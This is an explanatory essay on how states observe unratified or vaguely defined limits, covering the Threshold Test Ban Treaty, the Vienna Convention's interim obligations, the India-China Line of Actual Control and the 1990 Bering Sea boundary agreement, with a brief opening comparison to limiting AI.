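# Provisional and unratified limits in international agreements whose terms are disputed

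## How states can observe a limit that is unratified or undefined

States sometimes keep to limits set by a treaty that never entered into force, or by a temporary arrangement whose central terms the two sides interpret differently. They have kept to patrol lines, fishing boundaries and missile ceilings of this kind. Governments that want to limit AI would start from a similar position, because they share no definition of a dangerous system.

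In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither government ratified it for many years, but each announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The Arms Control Association dates the treaty's entry into force to 11 December 1990.

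The cap had four parts. The defining criterion is the property the parties care about, in this case the development of very powerful nuclear weapons. Instruments cannot measure weapons development, so the negotiators used a proxy, explosive yield, which instruments can estimate. The number was 150 kilotons. The counting rule is the agreed method for deciding what to measure and how to add it up, including whether an explosion that digs a canal counts and whether the cap applies to each charge or to the sum when several go off together. A companion treaty of 1976 settled both questions by setting limits of 150 kilotons for a single peaceful explosion and 1,500 for a group, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains.

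A dispute can concern any one of these parts while the others stay settled. Two governments might accept yield as the measure and disagree only about the number. A critic might accept the number but reject the proxy, arguing that a state can develop new warheads without exceeding 150 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) alleged Soviet violations, a dispute about compliance with a number both governments had already accepted. Governments can even disagree about the criterion and still stay under a cap, for example if one regards it as a first step towards banning all tests and the other as permission to keep testing.

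### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Most of the relevant law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, apply and end treaties. Negotiators adopt a text, and representatives then sign it. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty gives it that effect. Arms-control treaties usually also require ratification, the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound. Governments normally seek domestic approval before ratifying. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree.

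A treaty enters into force on the date or condition set in its text or, if the text sets neither, once every negotiating state has consented. Ratification by one state does not bring it into force. The parties must perform the whole treaty in good faith only once it is in force.

Treaties can take many years to enter into force. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, gives the example of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982 but which did not enter into force until 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996 and was still not in force in 2024, though it had 183 signatory or contracting states.

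### The legal forms of a provisional limit

Signing a treaty subject to ratification automatically obliges a state, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

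Rydberg treats this rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. The 150-kiloton cap could fall only under the customary rule, because its treaty was signed in 1974 and the Convention, which entered into force in 1980, does not apply to earlier treaties. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* likewise states that both governments had to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, because neither had indicated an intention not to ratify it.

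That probably requires less than full compliance. The standard examples are acts that would leave the treaty with little effect. In one, a state promises not to fortify a place on its frontier, then builds a fort there before ratification. In another, a state that has agreed to cede territory first disposes of all the public property there. Neither example shows where a breach begins when the limit is a number. It is hard to argue that one test at 160 kilotons would have defeated the treaty, even though it would have exceeded the cap, but a long series of one-megaton tests probably would have.

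The law gives little further guidance. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, counts seven places where the Vienna Convention refers to a treaty's object and purpose, but the Convention's list of definitions does not include the term. Gragl and Fitzmaurice, in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call Article 18 one of the Convention's most opaque provisions. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has found a violation of it. The threshold for a breach is lower once a treaty is in force. Under Article 60, as reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), a state materially breaches a treaty by violating a single provision essential to its object or purpose.

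Some lawyers read Article 18 more strictly for weapons bans. Rydberg cites the argument that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions before it entered into force. This stricter reading suits a complete ban better than a ceiling, because any use of a banned weapon contradicts the ban's purpose, whereas a small excess over a ceiling may not contradict the ceiling's purpose.

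To end its duty, a signatory must make clear that it does not intend to become a party, and states have done this with varying formality. The United States sent notes to the UN Secretary-General about the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2002 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. Russia used a public statement for START II, a missile treaty. The American position on the test-ban treaty is less clear. After the Senate rejected it in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to several signatories. Rydberg reads the letter as a declaration that the United States would not become a party, but Albright also promised that it would keep acting in accordance with its obligations as a signatory. Rydberg doubts that the letter ended the duty. At the Vienna conference, France suggested that a state could show its intention simply by defeating the treaty's purpose. The suggestion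 drew heavy criticism because it would have made the rule pointless.

Provisional application is the stronger form, and it applies only if states choose it. Article 25 allows them to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. According to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, provisional application normally creates a legal obligation to apply the provisions concerned, and a state that breaches them incurs international responsibility. The Guide is not itself binding; the UN General Assembly took note of it and encouraged its circulation in *A/RES/76/113* (2021). If the two governments had provisionally applied the 1974 treaty, a deliberate test above 150 kilotons would have been a breach in itself.

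Their 1976 announcements resemble provisional application but do not obviously qualify as it. The International Law Commission accepts that a state may start provisional application by a declaration, but only if the other states expressly accept it. Practice has been looser. When Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's organisation passed the declaration on to the parties, and none objected.

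A state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission considered borrowing the notice period that applies to withdrawal from some treaties in force, but declined, partly to keep the mechanism flexible and partly because it found too little practice to draw on. Unless the negotiators include a notice period, a provisional limit can end with very little warning. A state may also stop applying a treaty provisionally for other reasons and still hope to ratify it. Swiss law, for instance, ends provisional application if the government does not send the treaty to parliament within six months.

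A political commitment is a public undertaking that creates no treaty obligation. The International Law Commission is working on a definition, and the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional version in June 2026. That version covers written agreements between states or international organisations that do not, as such, create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). Participants keep such commitments to protect their reputations and because they expect the other side to reciprocate. A participant can leave without any legal procedure, and the penalty for breaking the commitment is political.

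The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked this way, at least as the US government understood it. The State Department described its contents as political commitments. President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits on enriched uranium the following year.

Under the drafting committee's test, whether a text is political or legal depends on the participants' intention, not on its label. Fife notes that even a document titled "memorandum of understanding" needs to be examined case by case. A clause that disclaims legal force is "normally sufficient" evidence, but other provisions may contradict it. Some members wanted such a clause to create a presumption, while others objected that this would let governments freely put binding terms in the rest of the text. A government that wants a purely political limit would be wise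 to leave out a dispute-settlement clause, which suggests that the text is legally binding.

In parallel unilateral restraint, each state holds back without a joint text and watches whether the others do the same. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) describes the nuclear testing moratoria of its time, which states observed while the comprehensive ban was not in force. Such a policy is not usually legally binding, and a state can end its restraint by changing the policy. But in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, so a government that wants to keep its freedom has to word its statements carefully. Because each state describes its own restraint, two states may also be observing slightly different limits without knowing it.

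### Why parties leave terms open

None of these forms requires the parties to agree on what a limit is for. Sometimes negotiators avoid the question on purpose by choosing wording that each side can read in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger. The best-known case is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which the Council adopted unanimously after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Its English text calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" before "territories". Israel could read this as some of the territories, and the Arab states could read it as all of them. The French text fits the second reading more easily.

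Domestic politics also gives governments reasons to keep terms vague or avoid ratification. A government has to defend the text before its own legislature and public, and a precise definition is easier for opponents to attack. Vague wording allows two governments to describe the same agreement differently at home. A government can also use a political commitment or a parallel announcement to avoid a ratification vote that it might lose. The International Law Commission's Guide warns against using provisional application to bypass domestic procedures.

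In a territorial dispute, a state's main fear is that if it keeps its patrols behind a line, its rival may later cite that restraint as an admission that the line is the border. The usual remedy is a without-prejudice clause, which provides that observing the arrangement concedes nothing about the underlying claim. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a strong version. Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica and others rejected those claims, so the parties agreed that nothing done while the treaty is in force would support or weaken any claim. The law of the sea has a similar rule for provisional arrangements in waters that two states claim.

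Without-prejudice clauses can stop a lawyer from using a patrol pattern as evidence, but they cannot undo a road, an airstrip or a settlement, so a party that gains ground under such a clause still holds it.

### Focal points, and the case against ambiguity

Rivals who disagree about the reason for a limit may still settle on the same one because each expects the other to choose it. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because each person could expect the other to think of it, even though nothing made it the best place to meet. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

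He extended the idea to bargaining between opponents. Suppose one government wants a cap of 100 units and its rival wants 200, but both prefer any cap in between to no cap, and each expects the other to abandon restraint if it exceeds the cap. Neither then gains by exceeding whatever cap they both expect, whether that is 120, 150 or 180. Self-interest can keep any of these caps stable, but it doesn't determine which one the governments choose. A round number, a river or a figure in a signed text can settle the choice because it stands out to both sides. This may be a large part of what an unratified treaty contributes, since Article 18 gives its number little legal protection, but both governments know after signature which number to expect.

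Schelling applied the argument to limits in war. "No gas" is a stable rule because everyone can recognise it, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and has no obvious stopping place. On this account, the parties need to share an expectation about conduct but can hold it for different reasons. The evidence from his meeting problem is informal, though. His respondents lived in New Haven, a train ride from Grand Central, and rival states may share far fewer cues.

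Critics of ambiguity reply that it only postpones the conflict. The parties to Resolution 242 were still arguing decades later about what its wording required. Ambiguity can also reward whoever pushes first. Schelling himself described how this works in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up in the water, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth a punishment. A state can treat an unclear limit the same way, and each unanswered step becomes the starting point for the next.

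The law of treaties gives states another reason to protest each time a rival advances. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a treaty means, so a state that stays silent risks having its silence read as agreement. Those protests can erode the calm that the vague wording created.

Defenders of ambiguity answer that the realistic alternative is often no agreement at all. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe how a clearer text would have fared. But the objection to ambiguity is stronger for some parts of a limit than for others. Two governments can disagree for decades about why a cap exists and still both see when one of them has exceeded it. If they disagree about how to count, each can exceed the other's version of the cap while claiming to comply with its own.

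## The Line of Actual Control between India and China

In 1993 India and China agreed to keep their forces behind the Line of Actual Control, which runs for some 3,500 kilometres across the Himalayas and the high desert of Ladakh. Unlike the 150-kiloton cap, which was a clear number in a treaty not yet in force, this limit is part of an agreement that took effect on the day it was signed. But the two governments have never drawn the line together on a map, and they disagree about where it lies.

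India and China dispute sovereignty over territory along their border. India claims Aksai Chin, a plateau of about 38,000 square kilometres that China administers in the west. China claims about 90,000 square kilometres in the east, where India governs the state of Arunachal Pradesh, according to an essay in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security. The Line of Actual Control uses control as a proxy for sovereignty, on the theory that the two armies can at least agree on who holds which valley. But India and China have not agreed on what counts as control of a ridge that soldiers visit a few times a year, or on the date at which control should be assessed.

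### From Zhou's letter to the war of 1962

The term "Line of Actual Control" comes from a letter that Zhou Enlai, China's premier, sent to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, on 7 November 1959, shortly after a border clash near the Kongka Pass. Beijing later published the letter in *The Sino-Indian Boundary Question* as Chou (1959), using an older spelling of his name. Zhou proposed that both armies withdraw 20 kilometres and stop patrolling the ground they left, while civil officials and unarmed police stayed. They would measure the distance in the east from the McMahon Line, which dates from a 1914 conference and which China considers illegal, and in the west from "the line up to which each side exercises actual control", for which Zhou gave no coordinates.

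Nehru rejected the plan nine days later. China had already built a road across Aksai Chin, so a withdrawal measured from existing positions would have left it with most of the ground India wanted back. Nehru told parliament that the plan was impracticable because China would keep some 8,000 square miles, according to *Indian-Chinese Talks on Border*, a news report from that month on Papers Past. For Ladakh, he proposed instead that each army retire behind the line the other claimed. Although this applied to both armies, a CIA study judged that it would have amounted to a Chinese withdrawal from Aksai Chin and the road. Zhou replied in December by arguing from actual possession.

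In 1960 Zhou offered to give up China's eastern claims if India gave up Aksai Chin. Nehru refused, India set up small forward posts in disputed territory, and Chinese troops moved to surround them. China attacked in October 1962. On 24 October, as ThePrint recounts, Zhou again proposed that both armies withdraw 20 kilometres from the line of actual control. Nehru again refused. In November China declared a ceasefire and announced that its troops would withdraw to 20 kilometres behind the line of 7 November 1959, according to a Chinese document in the University of Maryland's digital archive. The troops withdrew across the McMahon Line in the east but kept the territory they had captured in the west.

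India objected to the date of the Chinese line as well as its location. It wanted both armies to return to their positions of 8 September 1962, before the Chinese offensive, so that the line would exclude gains made in the war. In a book quoted by The Wire, former Indian national security adviser Shivshankar Menon wrote that India saw the Chinese line as a disconnected series of points that could be joined in many ways. India also feared that the vagueness would let China keep changing the situation on the ground by force.

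### The agreements of 1993 and 1996

Neither army patrolled the line very actively until the mid-1970s. The risk of a fight grew as patrols increased. In 1986 an Indian patrol found that Chinese troops had taken over an Indian observation post in the Sumdorong Chu valley, in the east. Both countries then moved large forces towards the border, and they did not agree to leave the valley until 1995. This crisis led to the rules of the 1990s.

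Article 1 of the 1993 agreement, reproduced in full in the Stimson Center's *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace along the Line of Actual Control* (1993), contains most of what the two sides agreed. Until they settle the boundary, they "shall strictly respect and observe" the line. Neither may use or threaten force, and personnel who cross the line must pull back at once when the other side cautions them. The two sides are also to jointly check and determine, "when necessary", the segments where they disagree about where the line runs.

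The duty to pull back works only where both sides accept the same line. In a disputed segment, Indian and Chinese patrols can each caution the other for crossing, and both can cite Article 1. The joint check was supposed to resolve such cases, but the agreement set no deadline or method for it.

Article 6, the without-prejudice clause, says that references to the line do not affect either side's position on the boundary. India can therefore observe the line without giving up its claim to Aksai Chin, and China can do so without giving up its claim to Arunachal Pradesh. The clause allowed the two governments to sign in 1993, but it did not settle which line they had agreed to observe. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, wrote that the text left "line of actual control" unqualified so that it would mean the line as it stood in 1993. An Indian general reports this in a 2021 article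 for the Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in Delhi. In 2020, China's foreign ministry told an Indian newspaper that the line was that of 7 November 1959. India replied that it had never accepted that line.

The *Agreement between the Government of the Republic of India and the Government* (1996), in the Peace Agreements Database, added specific military limits. Both sides would avoid exercises of more than one division, about 15,000 troops, close to the line, and would give notice of any exercise involving more than about 5,000. Combat aircraft would not fly within 10 kilometres of the line without advance notice to the other side. Within two kilometres of the line, neither side would open fire, set off explosives or hunt with guns, except for routine practice on small-arms ranges. The two sides also agreed to set ceilings on troops, tanks and heavy guns, but left the numbers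 to be decided later.

All these distances are measured from a line whose position India and China dispute. Suppose their versions of the line are eight kilometres apart and Chinese engineers blast rock midway between them. By China's version, the engineers are four kilometres inside their own territory, where the two-kilometre rule does not apply. By India's version, they are four kilometres over the line and should not be there.

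In Article X, the two sides acknowledged that full implementation of some provisions "will depend on" a common understanding of where the line runs. They agreed to speed up clarification, starting with the segments they saw differently, and to exchange maps of the whole line as soon as possible. They would apply the measures on an interim basis, without prejudice to their positions on the boundary or on the alignment of the line. The reference to alignment went further than the 1993 clause, because a government could now follow every rule in the agreement without conceding even where the line was.

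### Why clarification failed

In 2000 the two governments exchanged maps of the middle sector, which runs along the Indian states of Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand and is the least contentious of the three sectors. In 2002 their experts turned to the western sector, which includes Ladakh and Aksai Chin. They looked at each other's maps but did not complete the exchange, and they never took up the eastern sector. India says that work on clarifying the line continued until 2003 and stopped because China was unwilling to pursue it. There is little public evidence about the 2002 meeting, and most of it comes from Indian officials.

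One explanation is that the procedure rewarded exaggeration. Each side had to submit its own perception of the line, and there was no agreed test of control to check it against. If both expected a compromise near the middle, each could expect to gain about half a kilometre for every extra kilometre it claimed. China's ambassador to India, Sun Weidong, gave a version of this argument in July 2020, when he said that the process could not move on because disputes would arise if one side put forward its own perception of the line. The explanation also fits the success in the middle sector, where there was less ground to gain by exaggerating.

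Another explanation is that China feared a clarified line would become the border. In the mid-1980s it had withdrawn the idea of a swap and begun to demand Tawang, a Buddhist centre in Arunachal Pradesh that India holds. Agreement on who controlled what would have strengthened India's position there, despite the without-prejudice clause. This does not easily explain why the exchange broke down over the west, where China already held most of what it wanted and had the least to lose from a fixed line. The explanation could still be right if Chinese officials were thinking ahead, because a method they accepted in Ladakh would have been hard to refuse in the east.

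Both governments also had reasons to wait. Menon thought the boundary settlement was taking so long because each side believed its relative position would improve with time. India was behind in building roads and posts and may not have wanted to fix the line before catching up. South Asian Voices adds that the unclarified line let China put pressure on India, and that China came to prefer a code of conduct for troops, which India rejected. In 2015, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi publicly asked China to resume clarifying the line, without success.

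Exaggerated claims probably explain why the attempt to clarify the line collapsed in 2002 better than fear of a permanent border does. They do not explain why China declined to try again for so long. Fear of a permanent border and the value of leverage are more persuasive reasons for that. China's own explanations are hard to reconcile. Its ambassador argued in July 2020 that clarification would cause disputes, but two months later its foreign ministry maintained that the line was already very clear.

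### How the undefined line works on the ground

Where the two countries' versions of the line differ, each army patrols towards its own, so both enter the same ground. In Ladakh, Indian troops go out to numbered patrol points, check the area and return. A government committee, the China Study Group, sets these points, which mark the limit of patrolling and in some places fall short of the line India claims. Regular patrols are meant to show control. If they stop, the other side may treat their absence as a change in who controls the area.

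India and China later agreed on further rules to make these encounters safer. The 1996 agreement already required self-restraint and immediate consultation when personnel came face to face because of differences over the line. A 2005 protocol set out a procedure for such encounters, requiring both patrols to stop and return to their bases without using force or leaving marks on the spot. A separate 2005 agreement set out political principles for a final settlement and repeated the duty to respect the line. In 2013 the two governments agreed not to tail each other's patrols where they had no common understanding of the line.

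Soldiers in a face-off carried weapons but, by long practice, did not fire them. They pushed, shouted and sometimes threw stones, as they did beside Pangong Lake in August 2017. Indian officials call accidental crossings "transgressions" and deliberate ones "incursions". This distinction works as an informal tolerance clause, though it depends on guessing what the other patrol intended.

### Depsang and Galwan

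The face-off drill depends on both patrols going home. In April 2013 a Chinese platoon pitched tents on the Depsang plain in northern Ladakh, about 19 kilometres inside the line as India saw it. Indian troops camped opposite them, and both groups withdrew after three weeks. South Asian Voices suggests that China may have wanted India to dismantle new posts elsewhere near the line and accept a freeze on building. India did remove some structures at Chumar, further south. The 2013 border agreement followed in October, but it included no way to make either side remove a camp.

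In the spring of 2020 Chinese troops moved forward at several places in eastern Ladakh, and India sent reinforcements. Commanders agreed on 6 June to step back. On the night of 15 June soldiers fought for hours with clubs, iron rods and stones near Patrol Point 14 in the Galwan valley. India accused the Chinese of trying to put up a structure on the Indian side of the line, and China accused the Indians of crossing it. Within a day India reported 20 dead. China acknowledged four deaths only in February 2021. Reuters' *India says border peace critical to ties with China* (2026) still gives these death tolls.

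Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, said afterwards that the Indian soldiers had been armed but had followed the practice of not using firearms in face-offs, which he traced to the 1996 and 2005 agreements. Within months, however, India gave its commanders more freedom to authorise firing, and the two armies used firearms at the line for the first time in decades, around Pangong lake.

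### Buffer zones and the 2024 patrolling arrangement

Between July 2020 and September 2022, commanders separated their troops at Galwan, Pangong, Gogra and Hot Springs. At each place, both armies withdrew an agreed distance and suspended patrols in the area between them. Commanders can create such buffer zones without agreeing on the line, because they need to settle only where each army will stand. The zones resemble, on a scale of a few kilometres, what Zhou proposed for the whole frontier in 1959.

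The 2021 arrangement also revived India's old objection, because the zone without patrols on the north bank of the Pangong lake covers ground that India regards as its own. India puts the line there at a spur called Finger 8 and had patrolled towards it on foot. Under the arrangement, Chinese troops stay east of Finger 8 and Indian troops stay near Finger 3. China also gave up ground, since it had to leave the part of this zone that it had occupied in 2020. In a paper that Indian newspapers reported on in January 2023, P. D. Nitya, a police officer in Leh, wrote that India no longer had a presence at 26 of 65 patrol points in eastern Ladakh. Indian defence officials replied that India had lost no territory through disengagement and that the restrictions on patrolling applied to both armies.

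Disengagement took longest at Depsang and Demchok. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrolling arrangements for both places, and Modi and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Kazan. Troops then disengaged there, as The Indian Express' *India, China Corps Commanders hold talks in Arunachal Pradesh* (2026) recounts, and patrols resumed. The governments did not publish the terms. The arrangements left in place the earlier buffer zones, which Jaishankar described to parliament as temporary and open to review.

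### The position in late 2026

In August 2025 the special representatives who lead the two countries' boundary talks created an expert group to look for an "early harvest" in delimitation (agreeing where a boundary runs on a map). They also set up a working group on border management and agreed to hold regular meetings between senior commanders in the middle and eastern sectors, as already happens in the west. Hindustan Times' *India, China agree on early boundary delimitation push in new 8-point consensus* cites reports that the governments are considering segments where they have few differences. That would repeat the approach of 2000, when they started with the easiest sector.

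A year later neither group had terms of reference, and agreeing on them was still the first task when the representatives met again on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026). The two men also discussed how to improve understanding of the line "in appropriate areas", a much narrower goal than their governments' 1996 promise to exchange maps of the entire line.

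By then the friction had moved east to Arunachal Pradesh. ThePrint reported that patrols had met in late July near the village of Taksing, 2.5 kilometres inside territory that India controls, and that Chinese soldiers left but returned in August and pitched tents. An Indian defence spokesperson called such reports unsubstantiated. Das (2026) reported in *Arunachal Congress Chief Alleges Fresh Chinese Intrusions in Upper Subansiri* that Bosiram Siram, a local opposition politician, alleged that China had been adding shelters and tracks in disputed areas since 2023 and that herders now avoided some pastures. According to The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off* (2026), in October the head of India's border police confirmed face-offs at several places, and the foreign ministry said that friction typically arises when Chinese forces depart from established patrolling patterns.

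In that complaint, India was asking China to keep to the routes its patrols had used before, rather than to a line on a map. Both armies can observe those routes without agreeing on the line. Global Times' *China-India border situation ‘remains generally stable’* reports the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that its troops were carrying out normal patrols and abiding by the agreements. The two governments have published no list of established patterns, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

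Senior commanders met in the eastern sector in September and again in November. A source cited in *India-China military discussions, on for over 2 months, end for now* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) said de-escalation was visible on the ground. On 26 November China's defence ministry called the border "generally stable" and repeated its claim to Arunachal Pradesh. Outlook India's *Generally Stable* notes that Beijing had used the same words in December 2022, days after a clash near Tawang injured soldiers on both sides. Large deployments remained in the east as winter began.

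### Deaths prevented and ground lost

Jaishankar has said that Galwan ended 45 years without bloodshed on the border, counting from October 1975, when four Indian soldiers died in a shooting at Tulung La, in the east. Defenders of the agreements treat this record as the agreements' main achievement, but 18 of those years came before the 1993 agreement. Nuclear weapons, difficult terrain and a shared interest in trade may also have kept the peace. The agreements deserve more credit for the later years, when the armies were closer together and met more often. The Sumdorong Chu standoff had taken about nine years to resolve, while those at Depsang in 2013 and Chumar in 2014 lasted weeks and caused no deaths.

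The rule against shooting lasted longest and depended least on where the line lay. The written ban covered a strip two kilometres either side of a disputed alignment, but soldiers followed a simpler rule, not to fire in a face-off. As with Schelling's "no gas", anyone present could tell whether they had kept it. Even at Galwan, where the restraint on force had failed, the soldiers fought mainly with clubs and stones.

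Critics reply that this calm allowed China to advance in small steps. The general writing for the Vivekananda International Foundation argues that China kept the line vague on purpose, enlarged its claims during face-offs and then built roads and villages that would be hard to reverse. South Asian Voices reports that the number of disputed pockets rose from eight in 1995 to 20. The increase is weaker evidence of Chinese advances than it looks, because better roads and more patrols would also reveal existing disagreements. India was building too, and China regards some Indian posts and roads as encroachments. Most of the detailed public claims about lost territory come from Indian officers, politicians and journalists, and outsiders can rarely check them.

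The mechanism the critics describe is still plausible. Once a platoon has camped in a disputed pocket, the other army cannot remove it without breaking the rules on force, or prove a violation without an agreed line. Its main remedies are to camp opposite, occupy ground elsewhere or negotiate. So the clauses that made face-offs less deadly also made it less risky to advance. The gains were not always permanent, since Chinese troops left Sumdorong Chu and India regained patrol access at Depsang. But regaining access at Depsang took more than four years, during which both governments kept tens of thousands of soldiers on the frontier.

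## Provisional sea boundaries in the Bering Sea and off Korea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states with overlapping sea claims a general rule to follow until they settle a boundary. India and China have no such rule for their land border. Under the convention, a coastal state controls fishing and mining in an exclusive economic zone that reaches up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 km) from its coast. It also controls the resources of the adjoining seabed, called its continental shelf, which can extend further. Where neighbours' zones overlap, Article 74(3) requires them to make every effort to agree on "provisional arrangements of a practical nature", and in the meantime not to jeopardise or hamper a final agreement. Article 83(3) imposes the same duties for the continental shelf. A provisional arrangement does not prejudice the final boundary.

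### What counts as jeopardising an agreement

The leading decision on these duties came from a dispute between Guyana and Suriname, neighbours on the north-east coast of South America. Guyana licensed an oil company, CGX, to explore waters that both countries claimed. CGX ran seismic tests in 1999 to map the rock under the seabed and planned to start drilling in June 2000, as International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* recounts. Suriname sent two gunboats and forced the rig to leave before it could drill, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Suriname, Guyana maritime boundary dispute settled*.

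Guyana began arbitration in 2004. According to the US-Asia Law Institute's *Guyana v Suriname*, Guyana complained that Suriname had threatened force and made no effort to reach a provisional arrangement. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, reports that in 2007 the tribunal drew a boundary and held that both countries had breached both duties. The tribunal also held that Suriname had acted unlawfully in expelling the rig.

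The tribunal asked whether an activity would permanently change the disputed area. Exploratory drilling could, so neither country could start it alone. Seismic testing caused no permanent change, so Guyana could allow it. The tribunal also faulted Guyana for failing to tell Suriname directly about the drilling, and Suriname for sending gunboats instead of trying to talk. It declared the breaches but awarded no compensation. If the same test applied in the Himalayas, India and China could both patrol a disputed valley, but neither could build a road there.

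The duty looked weaker after 2017, when a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that Ghana had not breached Article 83(3) by drilling in waters that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed. The chamber reached this finding partly because the boundary it had just drawn put the wells on Ghana's side. A state confident of its claim may therefore be tempted to drill before the boundary is settled.

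The Convention does not bind both sides in either the Bering Sea or the Korean dispute, because the United States never joined it and North Korea signed but did not ratify it. But the US government accepts that the Convention generally reflects customary law, a position the U.S. Department of State repeated in *The Outer Limits of the Extended Continental Shelf of the United States* (2023).

### Two ways to draw the Alaska line

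In 1867 Russia sold Alaska to the United States, and Article 1 of their convention described the western limit of the territory. The line ran from a point in the Bering Strait due north into the Arctic Ocean and south-west across the Bering Sea. The negotiators were dividing land, mainly islands, so they did not need to know the line's exact course over open water. In 1977 both governments claimed 200-mile fishing zones and needed an exact limit between them. The convention gave places for the line to pass through but no method for joining them.

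Navigators commonly use two kinds of line. A rhumb line keeps a constant compass bearing and appears straight on a Mercator chart. A great-circle arc is the shortest route, the path of a string pulled tight over a globe, and on a Mercator chart of the northern hemisphere it bends towards the pole. Between two points on the 60th parallel that are 90 degrees of longitude apart, the rhumb line follows the parallel for 2,700 nautical miles. The great circle climbs to almost 68 degrees north before coming back down, and is about 215 miles shorter. Halfway along, the two routes are more than 460 miles apart.

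The Americans generally used great-circle arcs and the Soviets rhumb lines, as Secretary of State James Baker explained in a letter printed with the U.S. Senate's *Agreement with the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics on the Maritime Boundary* (1990). The agreement's annex lists one point near St Lawrence Island (64°05′ N, 172°00′ W) and another between the Aleutian and Commander Islands (53°44′ N, 170°19′ E). A great circle between them crosses the 180th meridian, roughly midway, at about 60°27′ north, while a rhumb line crosses it some 40 nautical miles further south. Because the great circle bends towards Siberia, the American method left more water on the American side.

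The two governments also disagreed about the location of one of the points in the convention. Although they had in effect accepted the same limit, together these differences in how they plotted it produced an area of about 18,000 square nautical miles, or 62,000 square kilometres, that each country placed on its own side of the line.

### The 1990 compromise

Negotiations ran from 1981 to 1990. Both governments accepted the 1867 line as the boundary for its whole length, then drew a compromise between their two versions of it. They defined the compromise line with more than 80 numbered points in a single coordinate system, because their national systems could put the same latitude and longitude in different places. Unlike the Indian and Chinese negotiators, the Bering negotiators had a text that named landmarks and disagreed mostly about method, so they could calculate the difference between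 the two versions and divide it.

The line also left some waters on the American side that lay within 200 miles of the Soviet coast but beyond 200 miles of the American one. If the Soviet Union gave them up by accepting the line, neither country could regulate fishing there or keep foreign trawlers out. The agreement calls these waters "special areas". The Soviet Union transferred its rights in three of them to the United States and received American rights in one area on the Soviet side. The negotiators placed the boundary so that each country received half of the disputed area in the Bering Sea, counting both the waters between the two depictions and the special areas there.

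The United States and the Soviet Union signed their maritime boundary agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. Under Article 7, it would enter into force when they exchanged instruments of ratification, but in an exchange of notes on the day of signing they agreed to apply it provisionally. McNeill (1991), in *America's Maritime Boundary with the Soviet Union*, wrote that both governments had been fully applying it since 15 June 1990.

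The US Senate consented to ratification on 16 September 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December without ratifying the agreement. Russia succeeded it as a party and took on its undertaking to apply the agreement provisionally, but has never ratified it.

### Why Russia objects and still complies

Many Russians believe that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave away too much to please the West. Rambler's *«Вторая продажа Аляски»* ("The Second Sale of Alaska"), a popular Russian article, claims that the Soviet Union received 74,000 square kilometres less seabed than it would have with a median line, which is equally far from both coasts. It also cites a 2003 estimate by Russia's state auditors that the country had lost between 1.6 and 1.9 million tonnes of fish. The article misdates American ratification to 1990, and its figures deserve caution.

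Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow May Soon End ‘Provisional Enforcement’ of 1990 Bering Strait Accord* (2020) likewise reports that the compromise left most of the disputed water in the American zone. Baker had told the Senate that each side received half. The accounts probably differ because Baker compared the result with the two versions of the 1867 line, while Russian critics compare it with a median line. Baker's comparison fits the negotiations, since both governments had agreed that the 1867 line was the boundary. But the critics' main complaint is that Shevardnadze should never have accepted that line.

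Russians also argue from domestic law. Anatoly Kuznetsov, editor of Russia's *Sea News*, said in 2020 that under Russian law a border agreement has no force unless parliament ratifies it. This argument would be weaker under international law, where a state generally cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. A narrow exception applies when the state's consent manifestly breached a fundamental domestic rule about who can commit it.

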